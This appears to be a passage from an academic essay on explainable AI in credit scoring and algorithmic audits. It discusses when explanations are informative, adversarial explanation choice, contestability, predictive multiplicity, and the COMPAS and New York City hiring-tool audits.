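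"The applicant's score was 59" is a perfectly faithful explanation of the refusal, but it adds nothing to the output. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Günther and colleagues therefore ask what a recipient can learn from an explanation beyond the output itself. They begin with a set F of all the functions that the model could be, given what the auditor already knows. This might be all weighted sums, for instance, or all decision trees. Two smaller sets follow:

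- F_predict contains the functions in F that give this applicant a score of 59.
- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the explanation would also be correct.

The explanation is informative if it restricts how the model could treat other applicants. More precisely, suppose the auditor draws a random sample of them. This condition holds if, with positive probability, some function in F_predict gives the sample a pattern of scores that no function in F_explain can match.

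An explanation can rule out a few functions and still tell the auditor nothing about anyone other than the refused applicant. The gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, because its output only changes at the splits. Learning that the gradient is zero for the refused applicant rules out trees that split exactly at the applicant's figures. But moving such a split slightly gives a tree that fits the explanation and leaves every score in the sample unchanged.

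How much an explanation tells an auditor depends heavily on what the auditor already knows about the model. If the auditor knows that the model is a weighted sum, the score and the three weights determine it completely, since the constant must be 59 − 28 + 35 − 6 = 60. Suppose instead that the auditor knows only that the score changes smoothly with income, and the explanation is that the score rises by 1 point per thousand euros at the applicant's income of 28 thousand. Extending that slope in a straight line gives 70 points, enough for a loan, at an income of 39 thousand. But a smooth curve can have a slope of 1 at 28 thousand and bend sharply just above it, so the score at 39 thousand could be anything.

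A limit on the slope does not make the explanation more useful. If the slope never exceeds 2 in either direction, the score at 39 thousand must be between 37 and 81, but the auditor could have worked that out without the explanation. What helps is a limit on curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. If the slope changes by at most β per thousand euros, and income rises by Δ thousand while the other inputs stay the same, then

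59 + Δ − (β/2) × Δ² ≤ new score ≤ 59 + Δ + (β/2) × Δ²

With β = 0.02 and Δ = 11, the margin is 0.01 × 121 = 1.21, so the score at 39 thousand lies between 68.8 and 71.2. This doesn't settle whether the applicant would have got the loan at 39 thousand, but the same bound shows that any income from 28 thousand up to just under 38 thousand would have led to a refusal, and that 40.6 thousand would have been enough. If β were 0.2, the score at 39 thousand could be anywhere from 57.9 to 82.1, and the slope would be of little use.

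Günther and colleagues prove similar results for the other methods. The SHAP results apply to the version that fills in unknown inputs independently of the known ones. As before, a counterfactual is strong only if it is the nearest one.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | smooth functions, even with limited slope; polynomials of any degree | smooth functions with limited slope and curvature; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
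| SHAP | decision trees of any depth; sums of one such tree per input | decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision of 100% | | decision trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | decision trees of any depth; continuous functions | decision trees of limited depth; functions with limited slope, if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
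| Strong counterfactual | | decision trees of any depth; continuous functions |

SHAP uses scores from all over the population, but the applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of real or invented people who share at least one figure exactly with the applicant. A deep enough tree can give everyone else in a sample any scores without changing those SHAP values. The proof assumes continuous inputs, for which exact matches practically never happen, so it doesn't cover a bank that records account age in whole years.

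The weak counterfactual "With an income of 45 thousand you would have got the loan" gives the outcome for one hypothetical person, and a complicated model could still refuse someone who earns 46 thousand. A strong counterfactual also shows that every hypothetical person nearer to the applicant would have been refused. When the bank measures distance in median absolute deviations, the nearest approved case has a utilisation of 48% and is at a distance of 0.88. The auditor can conclude that earning another 8 thousand euros, a distance of 0.8, would not have been enough. But the available programs search by rules of thumb and don't guarantee finding the nearest case, so an auditor should treat their counterfactuals as weak.

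An anchor with 100% precision works in much the same way. For the refused loan, it shows that the bank refuses everyone who meets the anchor's three conditions. If the precision is 95%, the exceptions could include everyone on the auditor's list.

That last result shows how strict the definition is, since it counts only what the auditor can rule out with certainty. If a bank correctly reports a precision of 95%, a random applicant who satisfies the rule has a 95% chance of refusal, which is surely useful for an auditor to know. Günther and colleagues leave such high-probability conclusions to future research. They do prove that if one explanation is uninformative for the complex models in the table, any finite number of them is too, provided that the anchors don't overlap.

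The definition is generous in one respect, because it doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals. For trees of limited depth, the proof uses a sample with more applicants than the tree has leaves. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves, so the restriction might only show up in a sample of more than a million applicants. A bank that states the depth of its tree meets the formal condition but may not tell the auditor much.

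### When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

All these limits apply even if the bank computes and reports its explanations honestly, and it may have reasons not to. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a customer who wants to contest a refused loan as discriminatory. Everyone in a cooperative setting wants the most revealing explanation, but in an adversarial one the bank knows that the customer may use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to choose one that is hard to contest.

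Bordt and colleagues argue that decisions by complicated models generally have no single true reason that a bank could be caught hiding. By choosing the method and settings, the bank can select among many defensible explanations without stating anything false. On the German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. Researchers have also shown that providers can deliberately manipulate explanations to mislead.

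An auditor could remove some of this freedom by fixing the method, its settings and the reference group before seeing any decisions, as with other audit criteria. The bank could still choose its model. Bordt and colleagues compared a linear regression with a random forest on a diabetes dataset. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they agreed. For a typical applicant in the German data, fewer than half the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression. An examiner who objected to an explanation would have to say why the bank should have used another model, and there may be no good reason if the two are about equally accurate.

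The paper concludes that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for meeting legal transparency duties in adversarial settings. That conclusion seems too strong for a bank that must follow a prescribed method and discloses a simple formula. It does fit a bank that picks its own method for a complex model and shows the auditor only the result.

### Checking explanations afterwards

Applicants might try to protect themselves by comparing the decisions and explanations they received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies a similar situation, in which an auditor has only a random sample of people, the decision on each, and the explanation each received. The paper treats an explanation as a region around a person together with a simple rule for predicting the model's decisions there. An anchor fits this description well, because its conditions define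 the region and its rule is that everyone inside gets the same decision. LIME fits more loosely, because it gives a linear rule but doesn't state the region exactly.

The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. To estimate how many explanations have a local loss above some threshold, the auditor needs to see other people in the same regions. If 2% of applicants satisfy the anchor for the refused loan, a sample of 1,000 decisions will contain about 20 of them, which is enough for a rough check. If the region covers only one applicant in 10,000, the sample will probably contain nobody else from it.

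Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this problem is unavoidable. For some models and explanations, any auditing procedure needs a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With fewer cases, its estimate for these is inaccurate at least a third of the time. They also describe a successful procedure for which the number of cases needed grows at about the same rate, so auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

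The region an explanation covers tends to shrink as the number of inputs grows. In the paper's example, the data lie on three nested spheres and the model puts the middle one in a different class from the other two. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or has a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. That limit is one ninth with three inputs, but less than one in a billion with 20, as in the German loan data. The example is artificial, and real loan data may be easier. According to the paper, anchors can still be auditable on tables with few inputs.

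SHAP doesn't fit the framework, because a SHAP value comes with neither a region nor a rule for predicting decisions there. An auditor who finds an approved applicant inside a supposedly perfect anchor for rejection knows the anchor is wrong, but can't use the neighbours' outcomes to catch a wrong SHAP value in the same way. Even for the methods that fit, a low local loss is only a minimum requirement. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that customers or campaign groups who pool their decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

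### Interpretable models, stability bounds and access

Rudin would avoid these difficulties by not using a black box. If the bank discloses its three-input formula, F_explain contains a single function and there is no separate explanation to test. She argues that an explanation which agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are. She also argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model. That is true of a simpler model that stands in for the original everywhere, but SHAP values for one applicant can be exact and still leave most of the model unknown.

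Rudin's case also depends on interpretable models being accurate enough. She argues that interpretability does not generally require a loss of accuracy when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as three rules based on age, sex and the number of past offences. Its long questionnaire is also prone to typing errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of containing one, 73% of forms will have at least one. The small differences in accuracy between models of the German loan data, described earlier, also support her view. Rudin's position is convincing for a credit score based on a few well-understood figures.

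Rudin concedes that good interpretable models take computing effort and expertise to build, and that companies may lose income if they can't keep a model secret. She suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. According to its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if it weren't proprietary, so an auditor needs access to the existing model more than a new one.

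Interpretable models are not an option everywhere. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree, and that many institutions already depend on large language models. Leonelli suggests leaving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of variables and probabilities that experts can inspect, while the language model translates text into the network's variables and back. That translation is still an unsolved problem. Interpretable models also don't remove every source of dispute. With the bank's formula, the main reason for the refusal still depends on the reference group. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them where the parties' interests conflict.

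Where a complex model is necessary, the provider could supply a stability bound with each explanation. The bound consists of a radius r and a number δ such that the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance within that radius. Günther and colleagues show that including this bound makes gradients informative, even for smooth functions with unlimited curvature outside the radius. For the refused loan, a radius of 11 thousand euros and a δ of 0.02 would give the same range as before, 68.8 to 71.2.

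The auditor then has to verify the bound from the model's structure, because test queries alone can't rule out a sharp bend in the curve between two tested incomes. A curvature bound makes no sense for a decision tree, whose output jumps at each split. The bank would have to disclose the tree's depth instead, which may not narrow down the model's possible behavior much. Unless the auditor verifies whichever number the bank discloses, the conclusion depends on trusting the bank.

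Access to the model helps more directly, because the auditor can submit invented applications instead of waiting for real people to turn up in a small region. If the auditor draws 300 random cases from the region an explanation covers, and the model's decision matches the explanation every time, the auditor can be 95% confident that the explanation is wrong for less than 1% of such cases. This is weaker than the certainty that Günther and colleagues require, but it would be good enough for many audits, and the method works however complex the model is.

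Bordt and colleagues reply that an examiner with this much access should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. Access to the code and the training data would also let the examiner check, for example, that the explanation software is a standard version with sensible settings. It wouldn't show which of several sound explanations is the right one, because Bordt and colleagues don't think there is a single right one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave open what kind of access an auditor needs. At the least, the auditor must know that the model answering the queries is the one that refused the loan, which requires good records or a cryptographic check.

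## Why explaining a decision is not yet justifying it

Suppose the auditor gets full access and confirms that the bank's explanation of the refused loan is faithful. The auditor then discovers that the bank recorded the applicant's utilisation as 70% of the credit limit, when it was actually 40%. The correct score is 60 + 28 − 20 + 6 = 74, so the bank should have approved the loan. The explanation was still faithful, because it correctly described how the formula produced a refusal from the false figure.

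### How a decision was reached and what supports it

Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at a result (the context of discovery) from the reasons that support it (the context of justification). Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies this distinction to credit scoring. A judge has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, even if intuition or bias influenced the decision, but nobody expects the judge to describe which neurons fired. Górski thinks technical explanation methods often supply something closer to a description of neurons. A judge may also rely on an expert witness, and Polish courts rarely depart from such experts' conclusions, but the judge can't just state that an expert decided the matter. Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a credit score.

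A bank that sends a refused customer a list of weights may satisfy a transparency rule without helping the customer, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". The customer should instead get the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument leading from them to the refusal, which a supervisor could also check. Górski therefore wants courts to read the right to an explanation in EU law broadly enough to include a justification. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, also want decisions justified, but they find no explicit duty to do so in either the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR) or its AI Act, although the AI Act uses the related language of accountability.

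Górski's evidence mostly concerns whether people understand explanations. In one study, lawyers were unsure how to interpret texts in which software had highlighted the passages that most influenced a classifier. In another, tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with. Neither study tested refused borrowers. The argument is still stronger for refusal letters than for audits, because an auditor who can recompute a score may find the weights very useful.

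The purpose of a justification also matters. For Tajouri and colleagues, a justification gives reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable to the person concerned. Muralidharan and Savulescu instead want an algorithm to help people understand why its decision is correct, which they think serves those contesting a decision better than showing them how the algorithm works. The two aims can conflict. An auditor needs to know whether the decision was correct, but an applicant might accept a well-written letter defending a refusal based on the wrong utilisation figure, or reject good reasons out of disappointment.

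According to *Argumentation and explanation in the law* (2023), however, justifying a legal decision and explaining it rationally both mean showing that the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against. Someone who justifies the decision endorses those reasons, while someone who explains it attributes them to the person who decided. This account works well for a judge or a loan officer, whose reasons others can report. SHAP values are different, because they divide a number among the model's inputs without giving anyone's reasons.

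### Intuition as a bridge

People often move from an explanation to a verdict without noticing that they have relied on more than the explanation. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that they also rely on intuition. For example, "High utilisation lowered the score" sounds like a good reason because most people already believe that heavy borrowers are less likely to repay, but the explanation contains no evidence for that belief.

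Sometimes an explanation makes a model's flaw obvious. Selbst and Barocas describe a model for predicting complications from pneumonia, which had learned that asthma patients were less likely to die. The pattern was real. Asthma patients monitored their breathing and went to hospital earlier, and doctors treated them faster because they seemed to be at high risk. But anyone with some medical knowledge could see that treating asthma as a sign of safety would be dangerous. Similarly, LIME showed that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied mainly on snow in the background, which is obviously not a feature of wolves.

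But if the pneumonia model had relied on a history of skin cancer, even an expert might not have known whether that was an error or a discovery. Selbst and Barocas also mention a real study which found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. A story about initiative is easy to invent, but it may be false. While writing about the snow example, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies were the ones in the snow, and concluded that the story would have been just as convincing the other way round.

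An inscrutable model is one that nobody can follow. An interpretable model avoids this problem but can still rely on nonintuitive relationships, which people can see but can't make sense of. Some legal scholars would forbid a model that disadvantages a protected group unless someone can give a sensible account of the relationships it uses. Computer scientists tend to remove the obviously flawed relationships and keep the rest. Both approaches need a default rule for the strange cases because intuition doesn't settle them, and machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that people would not have thought of.

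Selbst and Barocas therefore want to know why a model has its rules, which requires records of how its developers built it. A lender might want a score that minimises defaults, maximises profit or finds good customers whom other lenders overlook. Each aim can lead to a different prediction target and different data. The bank's formula doesn't show which aim its developers had. Records of their choices would help an auditor judge whether the system is reasonable. A carefully documented process can still produce the wrong decision about one applicant, as it did with the false utilisation figure.

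### Explicit norms

In *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer proposed making the standards for judging a decision explicit. In their approach, people defend or contest a decision by referring to norms, and a tool called Algocate generates evidence for and against it.

The bank might justify the refused loan by its norm that it doesn't lend to people who have drawn more than 60% of their limit and earn less than 30 thousand euros. The applicant might reply with another of the bank's norms, that it lends to customers who have repaid every earlier loan. If both norms apply, somebody needs to know which takes priority. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, describe a similar way to represent court precedents, with one rule favouring the plaintiff, one favouring the defendant, and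 a third stating which prevails.

An auditor can use norms as criteria stated in advance, but writing them all down is difficult. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, object that the method needs a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. With 20 norms, there are 190 pairs that might conflict. A bank might also have no norm about utilisation, only a formula fitted to past repayments.

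### What makes a decision correct

Freiesleben and colleagues avoid needing a full list of norms by starting from the lender's basic aim of lending to people who will repay. They distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. A person seeking recourse accepts the refusal and wants to know what to change, such as paying off some debt, while a person contesting it maintains that the bank got it wrong. Selbst and Barocas had already observed that counterfactual explanations mainly help with recourse, and that Wachter and colleagues concede that contesting a decision probably requires understanding its logic.

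A decision can be correct in two ways. It is normatively correct if it matches the fact that the lender cares about. If y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who wouldn't, the normatively correct decision is simply

d* = y

The bank can't observe y when it decides, so it has to work with probabilities. A decision is epistemically correct if it is the right one given the applicant's true features x and the risk that the lender has chosen to accept:

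d(x) = approve if p(x) > τ, otherwise refuse

Here p(x) is the true probability that someone with these features repays, and τ is the lowest probability the lender will accept. Suppose τ is 90% and the lender approves someone whose true probability is 95%. If that person then loses their job and defaults, the approval was epistemically correct but normatively incorrect.

The actual decision can differ from d(x) because the model's estimate of the probability may be wrong, and so may the recorded features the bank applies the model to. Freiesleben and colleagues define four levels at which someone can find fault with the result, presented here starting with the strongest.

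| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match whether this applicant would repay | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't match what this applicant's true features support | Wrong input values; predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some similar applicant | A counterfactual or an anchor, combined with a correct intuition |
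| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability estimate is wrong for some similar applicant | A LIME explanation, combined with a correct intuition |

If the recorded figures are accurate, an epistemically contestable decision is also somewhere contestable, and a somewhere contestable decision implies a somewhere inaccurate model. This no longer holds if the figures are inaccurate. The bank's formula could be right about everyone with a utilisation near 70%, and the refusal would still be wrong because the applicant's true figure is 40%. An auditor who checked the formula only around the recorded values would then find no errors.

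The top level doesn't follow the same logic. If an applicant's features justify a refusal but the applicant would have repaid the loan, the decision is epistemically correct but normatively contestable. Such a case is hard to prove because, if the bank never lends the money, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. When a student is accused of cheating, by contrast, the student either cheated or didn't, and there may be evidence of which.

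### Why an explanation finds an error only nearby

Counterfactuals, LIME and anchors can all produce explanations that look absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deep decision tree on the German loan data used in several experiments above. For one refused applicant, the nearest counterfactual was to ask for a larger loan, 1,382 instead of 1,344. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight. The applicant could reasonably object that asking for more money shouldn't make approval more likely.

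A counterfactual can conflict with the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. If the intuition is correct in this case, the model has made a mistake about either the applicant or the slightly different person in the counterfactual, so the decision about the applicant may still be correct.

The paper proves this with a simple example. Each person has one feature x between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment is x, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x from 0.5 up. Someone at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is correctly refused. Someone just above 0.25 gets an estimate just above 0.5 and is wrongly approved. The person at 0.2 could point to this neighbour as proof of inconsistency, but the remedy would be to refuse the neighbour.

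A LIME explanation can conflict with the intuition that raising an input should always move the probability in one direction. In the same example, someone with x = 0.6 gets a LIME weight of −2, although the true probability of repayment rises with x. The model estimates that probability as 0.8 instead of 0.6, but both numbers are above the threshold, so the decision is still right, as it is for everyone within 0.1 of this person. The general proof requires the linear explanation to fit the model closely enough, because otherwise the unexpected weight could be due to LIME's error and not the model's.

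Anchors can conflict with the intuition that certain facts are sufficient for a decision. The example model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, so this range is an anchor with 100% precision. Under a correct rule, anyone below 0.5 should be refused. The model is therefore wrong between 0.25 and 0.5, but its approval of someone at 0.55 is still right.

The result for anchors needs a qualification. If the refused applicant satisfies a correct rule that is sufficient for approval, then this refusal is wrong, not just some nearby decision. The person in the paper's counterexample doesn't satisfy the rule. An applicant who does can show that the refusal is wrong from the rule and the refusal alone, so the anchor adds nothing. It is hard, however, to find a rule that really is sufficient. A very high salary may seem to be enough for a loan, but the applicant's debts can change that.

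All of this assumes the intuitions are correct, and often they aren't. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old are very similar, but a lender has a legal reason to treat them differently. Very high incomes can come with irregular self-employment and a lower chance of repayment. Most models make errors somewhere, so finding one in a case similar to the applicant's gives an auditor reason to look further but not to reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues don't cover every explanation method, though they expect the same conclusion to hold for others.

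The refusal was wrong, but nothing in the explanation the bank's formula produces would make an applicant suspicious. Income counts in favour, debt counts against, and reducing utilisation to 48% would have secured the loan.

### Three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a lender's own standards, persuade it to change a decision: wrong input values, predictive multiplicity and neglected overruling evidence.

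A decision may rest on wrong input values. An applicant's employment may have changed, a credit history may list the same debt twice, or a court record may belong to someone else with the same name. If the model is otherwise correct, and the applicant can prove the true values and show that they lead to a different decision, the original decision is epistemically incorrect. A bank could hardly reject this argument by doubting the model it used to make the decision.

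Some errors are too small to change the decision. If the applicant's true utilisation were 60%, the score would be 64 and the bank would still refuse the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the data used about them and to be able to try a limited number of alternative inputs on the model. An explanation can also help applicants spot errors if it includes the input values. An applicant would see nothing unusual in "Utilisation: −10", but "utilisation of 70%: −10" might prompt them to check a bank statement.

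**Predictive multiplicity.** Developers make some choices on purpose, such as the type of model, some by convention and some arbitrarily, such as the random seed that starts the training. Other choices could have produced an equally good model that decides differently about the same person. Suppose the bank's procedure could just as well have led to this formula:

score = 60 + 1.2 × income − 0.3 × utilisation + 3 × account age

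With the original recorded figures, the applicant scores 60 + 33.6 − 21 + 6 = 78.6 and gets the loan. If the two formulas are equally accurate and the bank has no good reason to prefer its own, the refusal depends on an arbitrary choice.

To measure this, the bank would repeat its model selection many times with different choices and count the decisions. Only one decision can be epistemically correct for a given applicant. If 30 of 100 models approve the loan and 70 refuse it, then either 30 or 70 of them are wrong. This gives the paper's bound:

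probability that a randomly selected model is wrong ≥ the smaller of the two shares

In this example, the risk of error is at least 30%. This is the risk in the selection procedure before anyone knows which model it will produce, not the chance that this particular refusal is wrong. The bound can also miss errors that the models share. If all 100 models were trained on the same misleading data and wrongly refused the applicant, the bound would be zero.

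The models must also be a random sample, drawn without looking at the applicant's data. Otherwise the applicant could search for a formula that approves the loan, and the bank could search for one that refuses it. For the same reason, Freiesleben and colleagues require the models to come from the same selection process, not just to perform equally well. The second formula is good evidence if the bank's own procedure produced it, but much weaker if the applicant's lawyer searched for it.

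**Neglected overruling evidence.** The bank's three inputs leave out most of what might be relevant. Suppose the applicant moved from abroad two years ago and can prove ten years of punctual repayments on a larger loan there. The refusal may be epistemically correct given income, utilisation and account age, but wrong once the bank considers this history. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated in 1947. It requires people to base their beliefs on all the available evidence.

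They also offer a proof that using more features never makes decisions wrong more often on average, if the predictions are the best possible for the features used. This holds if the lender's threshold is 50%, but it can fail for other thresholds. For example, a bank that requires more than a 90% chance of repayment would approve 200 applicants who each have a 92% chance, and 16 would default. If further evidence showed that 100 of them had a 95% chance and the other 100 an 89% chance, the bank would approve only the first hundred. Of those, 5 would default, and the bank would refuse 89 people who would have repaid, so it would make 94 wrong decisions instead of 16.

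The evidence still benefits the bank. A threshold of 90% makes sense if one default costs as much as losing nine good customers. With that weighting, the total cost falls from 144 to 134. The principle still holds if the lender weighs its mistakes consistently, but the applicants as a group may be worse off.

In practice, the bank has no model that includes foreign repayment records, so the applicant has to argue that these records raise the chance of repayment enough to warrant a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. They think lenders should be most willing to listen when their model performs poorly or is very uncertain about the person.

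### The lender's own aims

The assessment so far measures the bank's decision against the bank's own aims. A lender that aimed to maximise late fees could also pass this test. Freiesleben and colleagues call the bank's aims ethical only in the sense that the bank is committed to them, and they leave discrimination and biased data to other research. If account age puts young people and recent immigrants at a disadvantage, the refusal could be epistemically correct and still unfair or unlawful.

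Other authors want a justification to cover the aims as well. *Transparency as design publicity* points out that counterfactual explanations assume the model's decisions are normatively appropriate. It proposes explaining the system's design so that the public can judge whether its use is justifiable. *Let Me Take Over* (2021) requires a contested decision to be correct and permissible, which means looking at its wider context. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017), the people affected by a decision act as the forum in Bovens's definition and judge the justification. As Tajouri and colleagues summarise this view, the justification should rest on standards that all members of a democratic society could reasonably accept.

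Starting with the lender's aims still has a practical advantage. Most disputes never reach a court, and a bank can't easily dismiss the argument that it turned away a customer it wanted. An auditor whose criteria come from discrimination law needs more than the definitions above, because they compare a decision with a fact about one applicant, and unequal treatment usually appears only when one compares many applicants. The framework also assumes that both sides benefit from a correct decision. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence, and who should mediate, when the interests of the applicant and the bank conflict.

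### How many decisions would multiplicity unsettle?

If any disagreement between good models were enough to overturn a decision, lenders might have to reconsider many decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues don't measure how common such disagreements are, but the two models that Bordt and colleagues trained on diabetes data, described earlier, disagreed on 6% of predictions. At that rate, a lender with 100,000 applications a year would have 6,000 decisions open to dispute, including some approvals that applicants would be unlikely to challenge.

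Equal accuracy is also not enough to make the choice between the two formulas arbitrary. The second formula always gives 0.2 × (income + utilisation) more points than the first, so with the same threshold it approves everyone the first approves and some other people. If both formulas classify the same number of applicants correctly, half of those other people would repay and half would default. A bank that loses more from a default than it earns from a repaid loan therefore has a strong reason to prefer the first formula. The choice is arbitrary from the bank's point of view only if the formulas remain tied after it counts its actual gains and losses.

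When the models disagree, it therefore seems better to have a person review the case than to reverse the decision automatically. An even split would warrant closer review than a split of 2 to 98. Reviewers could then ask for the other kinds of evidence, such as corrected data or a repayment history from abroad.

Training extra models costs money, particularly if each has to meet the same fairness standards, and letting applicants query the model may expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without this information, people can't use a right to contest decisions. They question whether a lender that can't provide it should automate the decision at all.

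### Reasons written afterwards

A bank that has to justify its decisions could decide first and write the justifications afterwards. It could cite the new account to defend this refusal, or cite a regular income to defend approving the same person. Górski notes that language models could write such justifications, which might only seem convincing.

*Justifiability and AI* (2026) responds to the general worry by distinguishing motivating reasons, which led someone to a decision, from normative reasons, which count in favour of it. A justification needs only the normative ones. On this view, the bank's refusal was right if its reasons are good and the facts are correct, regardless of when the bank wrote those reasons or whether the formula used them.

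An auditor still has to find out whether the bank's reasons are good, and one case isn't enough to tell. Suppose the bank claims it refused the loan because accounts less than three years old are too new. Another applicant with a two-year-old account and a utilisation of 70%, but an income of 39 thousand euros, scores exactly 70 and gets the loan. The bank evidently doesn't follow the norm it cited. It could add an exception for higher incomes, and more exceptions whenever the auditor finds another such case, until the norm just restates the formula in words. The bank would then have to defend the formula with data on who repays. An auditor can make it harder for the bank to adjust its norms in this way by accepting only those it wrote down before the decision.

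Motivating reasons matter again when the law forbids acting on a particular reason. If a bank turned someone away because of their nationality, a sound financial reason discovered later wouldn't make that lawful. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who contest a decision need to see its rationale as well as how the system works. They need both in a discrimination case because the stated rationale may be respectable while the model relies on something else.

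## Whether an audit needs an explanation at all

An auditor who suspects that the bank turned the applicant down because of nationality wants to know what the model based its decision on, and an explanation looks like the obvious way to find out. Yet two of the best-known efforts to audit algorithms in the United States, one on court risk scores and one on hiring software, explained no decisions at all. The argument that audits need explanations goes like this:

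1. An audit tests a system or a decision against criteria.
2. Some criteria concern outcomes, such as error rates or differences between groups. Others concern reasons, for instance that the bank used no forbidden ground, considered only relevant data, or applied its stated policy.
3. Evidence about outcomes cannot settle whether a system meets criteria about reasons.
4. Only an explanation can settle that.
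5. An audit against criteria about reasons therefore needs an explanation.

The definition of an audit isn't in dispute. The division of audit criteria into outcomes and reasons also seems right, but it means the argument doesn't apply to an audit whose criteria all concern outcomes.

### What ProPublica's audit of COMPAS could establish

For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth with the county's criminal records. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The journalists counted 5 and above as higher risk, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. For the defendants with two full years of records, they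 found:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The company that sells COMPAS objected, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, that these error rates ignore the different shares of black and white defendants who reoffend. Some arithmetic shows why that matters. If b is the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of higher-risk labels that turn out right, and c the share of reoffenders who get that label, then

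false alarm rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × c

Suppose that, in each group, 60% of the defendants flagged as high risk reoffended, and 60% of those who reoffended had been flagged. The false alarm rate would still be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because the groups reoffend at different rates. When those rates differ, a tool that makes mistakes can't equalise all three measures. Someone has to decide which measure counts, and knowing how COMPAS calculates its scores wouldn't make that decision easier.

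The study is much weaker evidence about why COMPAS gave the scores it did. After allowing for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, ProPublica found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. As Rudin objected, a model that doesn't use race could produce the same pattern. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* acknowledges that the company kept its calculations secret, so neither defendants nor the public could see what might be causing the disparity. Verma and colleagues say the study revealed systemic racial bias within COMPAS. It did show unequal error rates, which are a form of bias by one outcome criterion, but it didn't show whether race or something correlated with it caused them.

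Outcome records can sometimes show that a system broke a rule about reasons, but they can rarely confirm that it decided for the reasons claimed. If the bank's policy is to approve everyone who scores 70 or more, one refused applicant with a recorded score of 74 proves that the bank didn't follow it. The premise about outcome evidence is therefore too strong.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" of software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. Under the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate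 to get an impact ratio. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

One of DCWP's examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 37.5% of white applicants and 64.2% of Hispanic applicants score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.58. The example doesn't cover what the tool treats as culture fit or whether the score predicts job performance. A commenter in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* had objected to the draft rules for this reason, arguing that nobody can evaluate bias without considering whether the scores are valid.

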